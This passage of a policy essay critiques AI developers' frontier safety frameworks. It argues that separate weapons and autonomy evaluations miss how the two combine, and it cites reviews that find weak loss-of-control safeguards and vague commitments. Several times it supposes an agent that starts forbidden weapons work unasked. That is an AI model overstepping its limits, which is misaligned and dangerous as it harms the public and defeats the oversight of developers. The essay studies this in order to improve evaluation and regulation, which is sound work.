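The distinction already matters in practice for cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2026). Before the release, OpenAI explained that a model can reach this level either by finding and developing serious attacks on well-protected systems "without human intervention" or by planning and executing new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. Giving advice alone would not meet either criterion.

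The evidence on biological weapons mostly concerns planning and computational design. The Mythos Preview results show that an agent can do valuable skilled work in those areas, beyond answering questions. But that work usually produces a document or a computer model, so the assistance prong would probably cover most of it even under the advice-only reading. None of these results shows an agent making a weapon with laboratory equipment.

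The distinction matters more for routine work, such as months of purchasing and correspondence, which the weapons evaluations barely measure. OpenAI already offers always-on agents, called Dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and are suited to long periods of unattended work. A virology test cannot show how much such an agent would add to a weapons project.

Separate tests for weapons and autonomy therefore miss some, but not all, of what a model can do when it combines the two. Google DeepMind considers agency and tool use, which it calls "cross-cutting" capabilities, when it assesses every kind of risk. A careful evaluator at any company could also notice that one model did well on both kinds of test. But success on separate tasks does not show whether a model can complete a long project, in which an early mistake may ruin later work unless the model finds and corrects it. An end-to-end test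 would show this more directly.

Such a test would be hard to run safely, because a realistic version would have an agent make progress toward a real weapon. OpenAI instead measures "proxies", tasks that approximate dangerous capabilities, and adds evidence from experts and outside testers. Developers could use a harmless project of similar length and difficulty and count how often a person had to intervene. They could also give an agent an ordinary scientific assignment and check whether it started doing forbidden work. Together, these tests would cover much of the combination.

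### Reasons for the division and criticism of the frameworks

The strongest practical reason to separate misuse from misalignment is that they call for different safeguards. Google DeepMind lists measures against misuse such as verifying users, moderating accounts and fixing weaknesses that let people bypass a model's refusals. Its measures against misalignment include limiting what a model can access and monitoring its behavior. Banning a malicious user would not stop an agent that began weapons work unasked. This is a reason for separate safeguards, but a developer can still test for the combination and apply both kinds.

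A threshold based on autonomy can also miss dangerous help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. It also criticized the biological and chemical threshold for not specifying whether a model had to enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Tier 2 of OpenAI's SB 53 framework does not specify a percentage either, so a state official would struggle to prove that the company had put a model in the wrong tier.

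Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI found similar problems across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

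They found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because the companies concentrated on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Safeguards against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, and companies often described research plans instead of actual safeguards. Both weaknesses matter when an agent starts weapons work unasked, because this behavior falls between the fixed categories and preventing it depends on these safeguards.

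The scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and because the three current frameworks compared here appeared later. Newer reviews suggest that some problems remain. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, praised the new tracked levels but found the governance section thin and external accountability limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and misalignment. It also concluded that the industry's frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

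These weaknesses make SB 53 and the RAISE Act harder to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". Vague promises make transparency even less useful. Stelling and colleagues noted that it is still unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework. If a company promises to test weapons risks "as appropriate" and never tests an unattended agent, an attorney general would have to prove that such a test was appropriate. A specific promise to run the test before each release would be much easier to enforce.
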